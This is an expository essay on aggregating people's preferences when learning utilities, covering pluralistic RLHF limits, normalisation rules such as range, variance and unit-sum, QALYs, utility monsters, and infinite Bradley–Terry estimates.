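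However, the three agree in only 9% of cases, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method of this kind that finds the right answer must discard every case of disagreement. They tested the method by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter language model for three simulated types of reader, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The learned utility function agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for the standard method. This gain required extra sampling, because they kept drawing new answers for each pair until all three types agreed. Learning a separate utility function for each type and averaging them would use all the answers, but would require training and storing several models.

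Collecting more answers from each person helps only if the method uses the link between those answers. Gölz and colleagues show that even with several comparisons per person, their lower bound still holds for every rule that gives little probability to an option that loses to all the others, including RLHF and NLHF. The intense minority's favourite may be such an option, so a method that protects welfare must be able to choose it.

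Another remedy is to offer three options at once. Suppose half of one population ranks a above b above c, and the other half ranks them in reverse. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. In both populations, each option wins half of its pairwise comparisons. But when people pick the best of three, nobody in the first population picks b, while a third of the second population does. The populations differ in how utilities are correlated, since in the first everyone who ranks a first ranks c last. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices can identify such correlations and pairwise comparisons cannot, and it gives an efficient way to estimate them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites similar reasoning by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue for questions with three options when subgroups differ in ways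 nobody has recorded.

Response times could help separate utility from noise, and Halpern and colleagues mention them as a sign of intensity that datasets often discard. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions, assumes that evidence builds up noisily until it reaches one of two thresholds. Someone who is more cautious and sets the thresholds twice as far apart, but whose evidence builds up half as fast, makes the same choices and takes four times as long on average. Response times can therefore be used to distinguish caution from the speed at which evidence builds up. But that speed may also depend on eyesight, reading skill or familiarity with the topic, so inferring utility from it still requires some assumption about how people differ.

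Asking people whether a preference is strong or weak has a similar limitation. In the model of *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, one such graded answer per person is enough, for almost every threshold of strength, to identify the whole distribution of preferences. But the threshold has to be the same for everyone. If Ben calls every preference strong and Ana calls only her most intense ones strong, the learner will misinterpret both people's answers.

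### Why one comparison can suffice for linear utilities

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* finds that one ordinary comparison per person is enough to maximise total welfare. The example of the intense minority seems to contradict this because the example and the paper differ in what they assume about the form of the utilities and the questions a learner can ask.

Each person's utility is linear in d known features, and their weights form a vector of length 1. The learner asks each person whether they would like a change in the features in a direction picked at random, and it must be able to ask about every direction. It then averages the directions people approved, counting each rejected one as zero. The directions a person would approve fill exactly half of the space, centred on their weight vector, so the average for that person points the same way as the vector. By symmetry, this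 average has the same length for everyone. With two features the length is 1/π, or about 0.32, so multiplying the population's average by π gives the average of all the weight vectors.

The missing information about intensity comes from trade-offs between features. Suppose one third of the people care only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and two thirds slightly dislike it and care mainly about the second, with weights (−0.1, 0.995). If we ask only about the first feature, two thirds reject an increase, although the feature's average weight is positive (1/3 − 2/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.27). But if the increase comes with about a tenth as much of the second feature, the same people approve. Their objection to the first feature must therefore be weak compared with their interest in the second. The impossibility examples considered only a single pair of options, which cannot show such trade-offs.

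A person's trade-offs compare that person's concerns only with each other. Suppose the majority's weights were ten times as large, (−1, 9.95). Everyone in this model would still prefer the same option in every pair, so their answers would stay the same. But the average weight on the first feature would now be 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33, so an increase in that feature would lower total welfare instead of raising it. The method gives 0.27 in both cases because it assumes that every arrow has length 1, and it needs the common scale this assumption supplies to identify the average voter.

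The result also holds when people answer with Bradley–Terry noise. Here noise only weakens the signal, whereas in the work of Gölz and colleagues it was the source of all information about intensity. With two features and s = 1, the average of the approved directions shrinks from 0.32 to about 0.12, which increases the bound on the number of people needed about sevenfold. The result still requires equal lengths. A person with a longer arrow would answer more consistently and so add more to the average, but not in proportion to the length, because the logistic curve flattens here too.

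Asking about every direction may be hard. A hospital, for example, can't offer patients treatments with every combination of cost, pain and benefit. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* leaves restricted sets of questions as an open problem. Asking more questions of this type would not test the assumption of equal lengths, which gives someone who cares a little about everything the same influence as someone who cares a great deal, if both make the same trade-offs.

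## Rules for giving everyone the same scale

A normalisation is a rule that rescales each person's utilities to a standard form. For example, the method with one comparison per person gives every weight vector a length of 1. Normalisations use only each person's own utilities, so a learner that has estimated those utilities can always apply one, but different normalisations lead to different units.

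Take a list of m options. Let min_i, max_i and μ_i be the lowest, highest and average values of u_i over the list, and let σ_i be the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of (u_i(x) − μ_i)². Three common rules replace u_i(x) as follows:

| Rule | New utility of option x | What it makes equal for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Range | (u_i(x) − min_i) / (max_i − min_i) | The gap between best and worst |
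| Variance | (u_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i | The standard deviation |
| Unit-sum | (u_i(x) − min_i) / (m(μ_i − min_i)) | The total over all options, with the worst at 0 |

Multiplying all of a person's original utilities by ten, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the new ones. If a person is indifferent between all the options, the denominators are zero, so we leave that person out.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Caro have to choose one of four options:

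| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Caro | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation leaves them unchanged. The standard deviations are 0.43 for Ana, 0.50 for Ben and 0.35 for Caro, and their utilities sum to 1, 2 and 1.95. For variance normalisation, we can skip subtracting the means because that lowers every option's total by the same amount. Dividing by the standard deviations or by the sums gives the following totals.

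| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Variance | 3.58 | 3.41 | 2.82 | 2.00 |
| Unit-sum | 1.23 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Range normalisation selects b, while variance and unit-sum normalisation select a. The rules differ mainly in how they treat Ben, who is fully satisfied by either of two options. Variance and unit-sum normalisation both reduce the value of each of his favourites relative to Ana's only favourite.

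Range and variance normalisation are sometimes equivalent. If utilities are linear in some features and the possible outcomes fill a ball evenly, the range and standard deviation of a person's utility are both proportional to the length of their weight vector, so each rule gives all the vectors the same length.

### The case for a zero-to-one scale

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 (range normalisation), then adds them up. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow credited the 0-to-1 scale to Abraham Kaplan in 1951. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) gave the best-known argument for relative utilitarianism in *Relative Utilitarianism*, where they proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms for preferences over lotteries.

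Society's preferences, like individuals' preferences, must satisfy expected utility theory. Anonymity requires that it makes no difference who holds which preferences. Monotonicity requires, roughly, that if society is indifferent between two lotteries and a person who was indifferent between everything comes to prefer the first, society must prefer it too. Continuity requires that society's preferences do not jump when people's preferences change slightly. Dhillon and Mertens need an intricate version of continuity because even under relative utilitarianism, society's preferences can jump from a definite preference to complete indifference when two people's preferences become exactly opposed.

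The remaining axiom replaces Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which makes society's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) shows why Arrow's axiom is too strict. Suppose one person has utilities 1 and 0 for two options, another has utilities 0 and 1, and both have utility α for a third. Arrow's axiom requires the same social ranking for every α between 0 and 1, even though the third option is an excellent compromise when α is 0.99 and nearly worthless to both people when α is 0.01. Relative utilitarianism gives the third option a total of 2α and each of the others 1, so the third ranks first when α is above one half.

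Dhillon and Mertens keep only the part of Arrow's axiom that applies to redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is as good for every person. Dhillon and Mertens require that society's ranking of the remaining options not depend on what people think of redundant ones. In Brandl's example, the compromise is redundant only when α is one half, because both people then value it as much as a coin toss between the other two options.

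The axiom of independence of redundant alternatives fixes the scale. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, show how in a simpler derivation. Harsanyi's theorem already implies that society maximises a weighted sum of the 0-to-1 utilities, but it allows the weights to change whenever anyone's preferences do. A planner might give Ana more weight when she is in a small minority, or less when she prefers a to b and the planner thinks that is bad taste. To rule out the first kind of change, Börgers and Choo assume that the rate at which the planner trades Ana's chance of her best outcome against Ben's depends only on Ana's and Ben's preferences. Dhillon and Mertens rule out this change with monotonicity and continuity. Without continuity, Ana's weight could still depend on how many people share her preferences.

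Suppose Ana changes her mind about a redundant option, and it remains redundant. The planner's ranking of the other options has to stay the same, so the rate of exchange between Ana and Ben does too. If there are enough options, a series of such changes can turn nearly any preferences of Ana's into any others. Her weight is then the same whatever she prefers, so the planner can't penalise bad taste. Anonymity makes everyone's weight equal. Börgers and Choo require at least three people and more than six times as many options as people.

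The same axiom counts against the two rival rules. Suppose we add a redundant option, an exact copy of a. Nothing changes under range normalisation, but the other rules reduce the value of each of Ana's favourites because she now has two. Under variance normalisation, a's total becomes 3.46 and b's becomes 3.62, while under unit-sum they become 0.69 and 0.71. Both rules therefore switch from a to b. The forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists indifference to such cloning among its tests for normalisation rules.

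Other derivations of relative utilitarianism use different setups. Uzi Segal (2000) considers how to divide a bundle of resources as the amounts vary. Edi Karni (1998) and Karni and Weymark (2024) keep people's preferences fixed, as Harsanyi did. The 2024 paper, *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, measures how strongly Ana prefers one lottery to another by the equivalent change in her chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst. Under its impartiality axiom, society is indifferent between two lotteries if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between them and nobody else is affected. Raising Ana's chance of her best outcome by 10 percentage points therefore exactly offsets lowering Ben's chance of his by 10, so their weights are equal.

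This proof is easy to follow because the axiom nearly states the conclusion. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using the 0-to-1 scale to compare people is a normative judgment. Dhillon and Mertens's axioms do not mention such a scale, which makes their result more surprising. But their framework gives society no information beyond preferences, so someone who thinks Ben has more at stake than Ana can reject it at the outset. Börgers and Choo avoid the question of justification by treating their axioms as hypotheses about a planner's choices. A learner could then test whether a judge trades Ana's chances against Ben's one for one.

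### Equal influence and the variance rule

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) that a normalisation should give everyone equal say, and that normalising by variance does this best. They mainly discuss how to weigh moral theories that one is unsure about, but they treat comparing people as formally the same problem.

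In their geometric argument, a person's utilities for m options are a point in m-dimensional space. Someone indifferent between all the options lies on the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, and has no influence on the choice. We can therefore measure influence by the distance from the diagonal. The nearest point on the diagonal has every coordinate equal to the person's mean, so this distance is proportional to the standard deviation. In the example, the distances are 0.87 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 0.71 for Caro, and variance normalisation makes them equal.

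The argument relies on Euclidean distance. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, equal distance means equal range. If we add up the absolute differences instead, equal distance means equal average deviation from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that Euclidean distance is not obviously the right choice.

Their other argument is better because the squares come from the problem. Suppose we know nothing about what the rest of the population wants, and we give Ana's utilities slightly more weight. The extra weight matters only if two options are almost tied for first place. The chance that it reverses a near-tie between x and y is proportional to the difference between her utilities for them, and her gain if it does is that same difference. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to (u(x) − u(y))², and the sum over all pairs is a multiple of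 the variance. For the six pairs in the example, the sum is 3 for Ana, 4 for Ben and 2.01 for Caro, so Ben has about twice as much expected influence as Caro on the range-normalised scale.

Equalising only the chance of changing the result, and ignoring the gain, would give a rule based on the average absolute difference between options. Both results assume that all options are equally likely to be near the top. That assumption no longer holds once a learner has estimated everyone's utilities, so the argument supports variance as a fair rule to adopt in advance but does not guarantee equal influence on any actual decision.

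Range normalisation gives people the least equal say when one person sorts all options into good and bad while another makes fine distinctions and rates a few outcomes as extreme. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lies and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If both theories have the same range, a single lie is as bad under the first as the largest possible catastrophe is under the second. Sophie should then refuse to lie to a murderer to save her family. Under variance normalisation, the theory that forbids lies has a much smaller range than the utilitarian one.

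The published article tentatively concludes that variance is the best rule of its kind. But a collaborator on the project wrote in the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work had "in a certain sense" failed.

### What supports unit-sum

Sen mentioned the unit-sum rule in 1970, without recommending it, to show that the 0-to-1 scale was not the only symmetrical way to treat people. Researchers who study voting and the division of goods now use the rule widely. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects their reasons. The most direct is that each voter has a total utility of 1 to spread over the candidates, which resembles having one vote. Without a rule like this, whoever reports the largest numbers gets their way. Some researchers also interpret a utility as the probability that a person likes an option.

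Another reason to normalise, which Aziz describes as somewhat self-serving, is that it lets researchers prove useful bounds on distortion. He then shows that guarantees proved under normalisation imply something that doesn't depend on it. Suppose an outcome achieves 90% of the greatest possible normalised total. Then no other outcome would leave everybody at least as well off, and somebody better off, even if each person got only 90% of their utility from it. If there were one, 90% of its total would exceed the chosen outcome's total, which is impossible. Rescaling a person's utilities multiplies both sides of that person's comparison by the same factor, so the conclusion also holds for people's true utilities, provided the zeros are right. However, the proof works with any positive weights, so it gives no reason to prefer unit-sum to other rules.

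When people divide goods, unit-sum normalisation usually makes each person's utilities for the individual items add up to 1. If a bundle is worth the sum of its items, having everything is worth 1 and having nothing is worth 0. Unit-sum over items is then the same as range normalisation over bundles, so the arguments for range normalisation apply to it too.

When the options are whole outcomes, as in the example, unit-sum gives opposite preferences unequal weight. Ana's utilities are (1, 0, 0, 0), and suppose Dan's are the opposite, (0, 1, 1, 1). Range and variance normalisation make the two cancel out exactly. Unit-sum turns Dan's utilities into (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so Ana's wish for a counts three times as much as Dan's equally strong wish to avoid it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the rule for this reason, and its simplicity seems to be the only defence.

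Normalisation also doesn't ensure that adding up utilities treats people fairly. Suppose three heirs divide four paintings. The first values each at 0.25, the second values only the first two, at 0.5 each, and the third values only the last two, at 0.5 each. Each heir's values add up to 1, but the largest total comes from giving the first two paintings to the second heir, the last two to the third and none to the first. The first heir would envy the second even if we took away one of the second's paintings. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024) show in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* that with three or more people, even when utilities are normalised, maximising the product is the only additive rule that always prevents this kind of envy.

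### Which options should count

Every normalisation depends on the list of options. Suppose we add an option e to the original four, worth 0 to Ana and Caro and −1 to Ben. Nobody ranks e above any other option, so it cannot win. But Ben's utilities now run from −1 to 1, and range normalisation turns them into 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0. The totals become 1.95 for a, 1.5 for b and c, 1 for d and 0 for e, so range normalisation now selects a instead of b.

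Normalising over only the available options to avoid this makes mild preferences look strong. If only a and b are available, Caro's slight preference for b grows from a difference of 0.05 to a difference of 1, as large as Ana's preference for a. With two options, every normalisation makes each person's preference the same size, so the result is a majority vote.

Normalising over only the available options can have terrible consequences. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) discusses an example from David Pearce with five children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we normalise over these two options, the extra toys win by 4 to 1. If we also count the possible outcomes in which one of the other four children dies, the extra toy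 becomes a tiny part of each child's range and the cure wins easily.

Normalising separately for every decision can also produce circular choices. Suppose one person ranks three options x, y, z from best to worst, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. If each decision is between two of the options, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by 2 to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore normalise over all the decisions that might arise. This also allows a decision to matter much more to one person than to another.

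Peitler and Schlag show that no anonymous rule that satisfies expected utility theory and strong Pareto can be independent both of preferences about unavailable options and of which other options are available. A planner who keeps the first kind of independence and weakens the second only as far as necessary must normalise each person's utility over the available options. A planner who keeps the second and weakens the first only as far as necessary must normalise over all possible options. In both cases the resulting rule adds up utilities scaled from 0 to 1, provided that there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people.

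The example of the children is a strong reason to choose the wider set, and it also explains what went wrong with e. The possibility that a child could die shows how little a toy matters, and the possibility of e likewise shows that Ben's preference for b over a is only half as large as the biggest difference he could face. But Pearce's example includes a comparable disaster for every child, while e is a disaster for Ben alone. If we add an option worth −1 to Ana and 0 to the others, and another worth −1 to Caro and 0 to the others, everyone's range doubles and b wins again, by 2.25 to 2.225 on the new scale. Range normalisation over a wide set is defensible only if the set includes outcomes that are about equally extreme for everybody. Checking this requires the kind of comparison between people that normalisation was supposed to replace.

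Someone also has to choose which outcomes go on the list. Peitler and Schlag criticise an earlier proposal because it would let a planner justify almost any decision by handpicking the relevant outcomes. Their own rule seems open to a milder version of this criticism, since it depends on the set of possible alternatives "within a given setting", and reasonable people may disagree about where a setting ends.

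Variance normalisation is less sensitive to a single extreme option, but it requires a probability for every option. If e has a probability of 1% and the other four share the rest equally, Ben's standard deviation rises only from 0.50 to 0.52, while his range doubles. The probabilities can still change the outcome: if a has a probability of 40% and b, c and d have 20% each, variance normalisation selects b instead of a. Copying a produced these same probabilities, so a defender of variance normalisation can answer the cloning objection by splitting the original's probability between the two copies.

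Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's prior probabilities, held before any evidence, so that the scale doesn't change as the decision-maker learns. They admit that this rule would be hard to use in practice and that different people have different priors. They reply that combining people's preferences over uncertain prospects requires shared probabilities anyway. But it is easier to agree on the chance of rain than on how likely each conceivable policy is to come up for a decision, and there may be no evidence that could settle disagreements about the policies.

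### Differences in capacity and need

A common scale treats people as equal in some respect by definition, even if they are not. Sen gave the example of a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as someone else does. Suppose the disabled person's utility is half the square root of their income, the other person's is the square root of theirs, and they have 100 to divide. Maximising the unnormalised total gives 20 to the disabled person and 80 to the other. Range and variance normalisation both make the two utility functions identical, which removes the information that one person needs more. Maximising the normalised total therefore gives each person 50. That is an improvement, but the disabled person still has only half as much utility as the other. Equal utilities would require giving the disabled person 80.

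James Griffin, a philosopher of well-being, also rejected the 0-to-1 rule because people may differ in how good or bad their lives can become. Daniel Hausman (1995) argued that the rule is nevertheless the only way to compare people if utility just measures the strength of preferences. He took its implausibility as a reason to doubt that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that the rule is not the only way, because equalizing variance would work as well.

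How damaging this objection is depends on why one normalises. Range normalisation is almost certainly false as a claim that everyone's best and worst outcomes are equally far apart. But one may also adopt it because it is fair to give people equal influence, whatever their capacities, or because there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger. Karni and Weymark defend it on grounds of fairness. They accept that their rule treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not", and follow Robbins in calling this an ethical principle. Their position is reasonable for a vote on a new park, where everyone should have the same say, but much less attractive for distributing wheelchairs.

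*Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (2025) treats a related kind of scaling as a view about responsibility. The scaling divides each person's result by their ability, defined as the best result they could achieve if they could dictate the decision. This may suit differences in productive skill that we think people should be held responsible for, but it would be harsh if the differences came from illness.

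### What exaggeration can still achieve

If a planner adds up the utilities that people report, anyone can get the option they want by reporting a large enough number for it. Aziz notes that when goods are divided, a person who reports the highest value for every item gets all of them. Normalisation prevents this, because multiplying all of one's reports by the same number has no effect. Under range normalisation, one person's lie can change the gap between two options' totals by at most 1. Among a thousand people, it can reverse the order of two options only if their average utilities differ by less than 0.001.

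People can still gain by misreporting how their options compare. In the original example, unit-sum selects a, which is worth nothing to Ben. If he reports (0, 1, 0, 0), as though he wanted only b, then b beats a by 1.26 to 1.23. The same lie works under variance normalisation, where b wins by 3.72 to 3.58. Ben doesn't need to lie under range normalisation, which already selects b. Adding e makes range normalisation select a, but if Ben reports a utility of 0 for e instead of −1, his range shrinks to its old size and b wins by 1.5 to 1.45. This lie would be hard to detect from what he later does, because nobody expects e to win.

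If everyone expects a close contest between two options, the best strategy under range normalisation is to score the preferred option 1 and the other 0. When everybody does this, the totals only count supporters and no longer reflect how strongly people feel. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no normalisation of the relevant kind is immune to lying unless it makes one person a dictator.

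Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, is more optimistic about strategic behaviour in general. In his models of commonly used voting rules, strategic voting makes the option with the greatest total utility more likely to win. Voters abandon favourites that have no chance and support widely acceptable options, which indirectly expresses how strongly they feel. But if we want to maximise the total of honest 0-to-1 reports, strategic voting cannot improve the result, because honest reports already select the option with the highest total. Lehtinen describes the rule of summing 0-to-1 reports as highly manipulable.

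People still have an incentive to misrepresent their preferences when utilities are inferred from their choices instead of reported directly, since they can make a preference look strong by always giving the same answer. Normalising the fitted utilities limits how much influence they can gain this way, but they can still misrepresent which options they like almost equally.

### The quality-adjusted life year

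Health economists have used a common scale in real decisions for decades. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's health, where 1 stands for full health and 0 for being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as 7 QALYs. States that people consider worse than death have negative weights. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, compares the cost of a treatment with the QALYs it is expected to add.

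The scale resembles range normalisation but avoids some of its problems. Its two fixed points are the same states for everyone and do not depend on which treatments are under discussion, so adding an option like e cannot change the units. The weights usually come from surveys of the general public, for example with the time trade-off method, and apply to everyone in the same state of health, so a patient cannot obtain a treatment by exaggerating. However, the scale ignores how much a particular patient values health. By convention, a year in full health counts the same for everyone, and people with more years to gain can contribute more to the total.

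The main objection concerns disability. Suppose a permanent disability has a weight of 0.6, and a life-saving treatment would give ten more years to either a person with that disability or someone in full health. Saving the disabled person yields 6 QALYs, and saving the person in full health yields 10. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in 1987, because the disability puts people at a disadvantage and then lowers their priority for life-saving treatment. In 1992 the American government rejected Oregon's first plan for ranking treatments in its public insurance programme, partly because the plan appeared to discriminate against disabled people.

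One response is that the weights are wrong. People who live with a disability often rate their lives much higher than the public imagines. If we used their ratings and the weight rose to 0.9, saving the disabled person's life would yield 9 QALYs, nearly as many as saving the other person's. But curing the disability for ten years would then yield only 1 QALY instead of 4, so disabled people would have less claim to treatments that improve their condition. No single weight can give them full priority for both lifesaving treatment and treatment for the disability.

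Peter Singer and colleagues defended the QALY in 1995 by asking what people would choose if they did not know whether they would become disabled. They argued that such people would choose to maximise QALYs, because that rule gives them the best prospects overall. This is a version of Harsanyi's reasoning, and those who care about how benefits are distributed can object to both in the same way. Someone who is already disabled may also ask why a choice they never faced should bind them.

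Another response is to change how added years count. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, also reports the "equal value of life years gained", which gives every added year of life the same value whatever the patient's health. Saving either person's life in the example then counts equally, and a cure for the disability still counts for its full effect on health. But this measure can rank one treatment above another that everyone affected prefers. Suppose one treatment gives ten extra years in severe pain, with a weight of 0.3, and another gives nine extra years in full health. The measure ranks the first higher, although it yields 3 QALYs and the second yields 9, and nearly every patient would choose the second.

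## Utility monsters

A common scale makes it meaningful to add up people's utilities, but unless the scale has a top and a bottom, one individual can contribute any amount to the sum. The philosopher Robert Nozick turned this into an objection to utilitarianism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined utility monsters, who gain "enormously greater sums of utility from any sacrifice of others than these others lose". Taking anything from others and giving it to such a monster raises the total, so maximising the total seems to require giving the monster everything.

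*A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) sorts these beings by their marginal utility, the utility they gain from one more unit of a resource. High marginal utility is harmless if it soon falls as they receive more. A diabetic gains far more from a dose of insulin than anyone else, so maximizing the sum of utilities gives the diabetic insulin first, but only as much as the diabetic needs. Nozick's monster receives everything because its marginal utility stays high however much it already has.

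A huge range between the worst and best outcomes is a different property. Suppose a being gains only 0.1 from each unit but never stops gaining, and everyone else's utility is the square root of the number of units they have. Maximizing total utility gives this being nothing in a poor society, because another unit is worth more than 0.1 to each of the others until they have 25 units. If there are 99 others and 10,000 units to share, the being gets 7,525.

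*Negative Utility Monsters* (Chappell, 2021) describes a variant that starts in terrible suffering and gains more relief from each unit of resources than anyone else could gain from it. A large enough group can also be a utility monster, with a claim to nearly everything even if none of its members is unusual.

### Sharing a hundred units

Suppose we divide 100 units of a resource among 99 ordinary people and one monster. Someone with x units has a utility of k√x, where k is 1 for ordinary people and 100 for the monster. Equal shares give a total utility of 99 + 100 = 199.

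A person with utility k√x gains utility from a little more of the resource at the rate k/(2√x). If this rate differed between two people, moving some of the resource to the one with the higher rate would increase the total. The total is therefore highest when the rates are equal, which makes x proportional to k². The monster gets 10,000/(10,000 + 99), or about 99%, of the resource. Each ordinary person keeps about a hundredth of a unit, and their utility falls from 1 to about 0.1, while the total rises to 1,005. Diminishing returns, which apply to everyone here including the monster, do little to limit its share.

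The power means restrain it more as p falls, because a lower p gives more influence to the worst off. To see the effect of p alone, suppose that utility is simply kx. For p between 0 and 1, maximising the power mean is the same as maximising the sum of the terms (kx)^p. The rate at which each term grows is p k^p x^(p−1), and setting these rates equal for everyone gives

x proportional to k^(p/(1−p)).

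The same formula holds for negative p. At p = 0 each term is the logarithm of kx, which grows at the rate 1/x regardless of k, so everyone gets the same share. At p = 1 each term grows at the rate k at every x, so the monster gets everything. The table also includes a being with k = 0.01, which gets very little utility from each unit.

| Share of the resource | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Minimum |
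|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monster with k = 100 | 100% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Being with k = 0.01 | 0% | 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The monster in the first column doesn't need a large k. If utility is kx and utilities are simply added, someone with k = 1.01 would also get everything. If utility is k√x, the same person would get 1.02%. Diminishing returns therefore greatly reduce the monster's share when people are nearly alike, even though they barely reduced it when k = 100. Combining them with a lower p reduces the share further. At p = 0.5, a monster with k = 100 gets 50% if utility is kx but only 18% if it is k√x.

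Lowering p below zero helps the second being but harms everyone else. Under the minimum, the second being gets half of the resource, which raises its utility from 0.01 to 0.50 and lowers everyone else's from 1 to 0.50. Chappell cites Theron Pummer's name for an extreme version, the "Priority Monster", which is so badly off that giving it the slightest relief justifies great harm to everyone else. At p = 0 neither being gets more than an equal share, but only because the rule ignores k, so it would also give no extra help to a person whose disability makes each unit of the resource less useful.

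### Caps and equal scales

Range normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, fully resolves the first example. Over a range of 0 to 100 units, k√x becomes √x/10 for everyone, so each person gets one unit. The cap of 1 on how far a liar can shift the gap between two totals also applies to the monster, so the option it prefers is chosen only when the others lose little from it. If an option raises the monster's utility from 0 to 1 and lowers that of each of the other 99 people by 0.01, they lose 0.99 in total and the option is chosen. It would be rejected if they each lost 0.02.

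The cap doesn't ensure that anyone gets a decent share. If everybody's utility is kx, normalisation turns it into x/100 for everyone. The total is then 1 however we divide the resource, so the rule scores equal shares the same as giving all 100 units to one person.

Normalisation can also overcorrect and leave the monster with nothing. Suppose ordinary people have a utility of √x and the monster has 100x. A plain sum gives the monster all but 0.0025 units. After normalisation, ordinary people have √x/10 and the monster has x/100, so each unit adds 0.01 to the monster's utility, however many it already has. An ordinary person with one unit gains utility at a rate of 0.05 per unit, and that rate doesn't fall to 0.01 until the person has 25 units. With 99 ordinary people, the resource runs out before any of them reaches 25 units, so the monster gets nothing. The result would be the same with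 only four ordinary people. It would also be the same for a patient whose benefit from a long treatment is proportional to its length, if everyone else gets most of their benefit from the first few days.

The forum post *Destroying the Utility Monster* proposes a similar scale, on which everyone's utility lies between −1 and 1. Limiting each person's term in W also caps their influence, without rescaling their utility. For example, the term u/(1 + u) rises with utility but never reaches 1. With utilities of kx, maximizing W then gives the monster 0.19 units and everyone else 1.01. The monster gets about a fifth of an equal share and is still 19 times as well off as anyone else. A cruder rule counts utility only up to some level, say 10. The monster then reaches the limit with a tenth of a unit, and further benefits to it don't raise W, even if they take nothing from anyone else.

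Bounded influence, diminishing returns and equal scales are different assumptions. The sum of the k√x terms has diminishing returns without the other two. If everyone's utility is x/100, scales are equal and influence is bounded, but returns do not diminish. The term u/(1 + u) bounds influence and has diminishing returns, but leaves the monster's units unchanged.

Barta hopes to exclude the worst monsters with the more basic principle that we can have no duty to provide the impossible. Utilities that never stop growing lead to a demand for infinite resources, which nobody could provide. But the monster in these calculations needs only the 100 units that exist. Barta concedes that the argument does not exclude a being that wants all possible resources instead of infinitely many, and then accepts that using them all for such a being may not be a problem.

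### Monsters made by estimation error

The examples so far took the utilities as known. A learner that estimates them from choices can assign an ordinary person the utilities of a monster. Suppose Ana chooses a over b in 9 of 10 trials. In the Bradley–Terry model, her best-fitting utility difference is log(9/1), or about 2.2. If she chooses a in all ten trials, a larger difference always fits better, so the estimate is infinite. A difference of 3 gives ten out of ten a probability of 62%, a difference of 5 gives 94%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.95%.

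This can easily happen by luck. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that an option people prefer 80% of the time may win every comparison in a small sample. If 100 people each choose option *a* 80% of the time, about eleven of them will choose it in all of their first ten comparisons. Their true utility difference is 1.4, the same as everybody else's, but any one of them would decide the sum alone.

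Infinite differences in utility are even more common when each person compares each pair only once. If Ana prefers a to b, b to c and a to c, all the differences between her fitted utilities are infinite. With three options, she can avoid this only if her choices form a cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, in which case the model gives all three the same utility. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that, in general, the differences are finite only if, however we split the options into two sets, each set contains an option that beat one in the other set.

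Larger datasets don't necessarily meet this condition. *Evaluation of the Addition of Firth's Penalty Term to the Bradley-Terry Likelihood* (Meyvisch, 2016) rated 770 Belgian table-tennis players from a season's results. The median player had 61 matches, yet about 5% had infinite estimates. Removing these players doesn't reliably solve the problem, because some of the remaining players may have won only against them.

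Software may not report that an estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2021), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted the model to 262 basketball games, including 17 played by the Philadelphia 76ers, who lost them all. A standard program estimated the team's strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. The correct estimate was minus infinity, and the program had stopped searching at −19.24.

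Such a number could determine the outcome in a social utility function. Suppose Ana chooses a over b in ten of ten trials, and forty other people each choose a in four of ten. The others' estimated differences are −0.41 each, or −16.2 in total. If the program stops at an estimate of 19 for Ana, she outweighs all of them combined. If she had chosen b just once, her estimate would be 2.2 and they would outweigh her.

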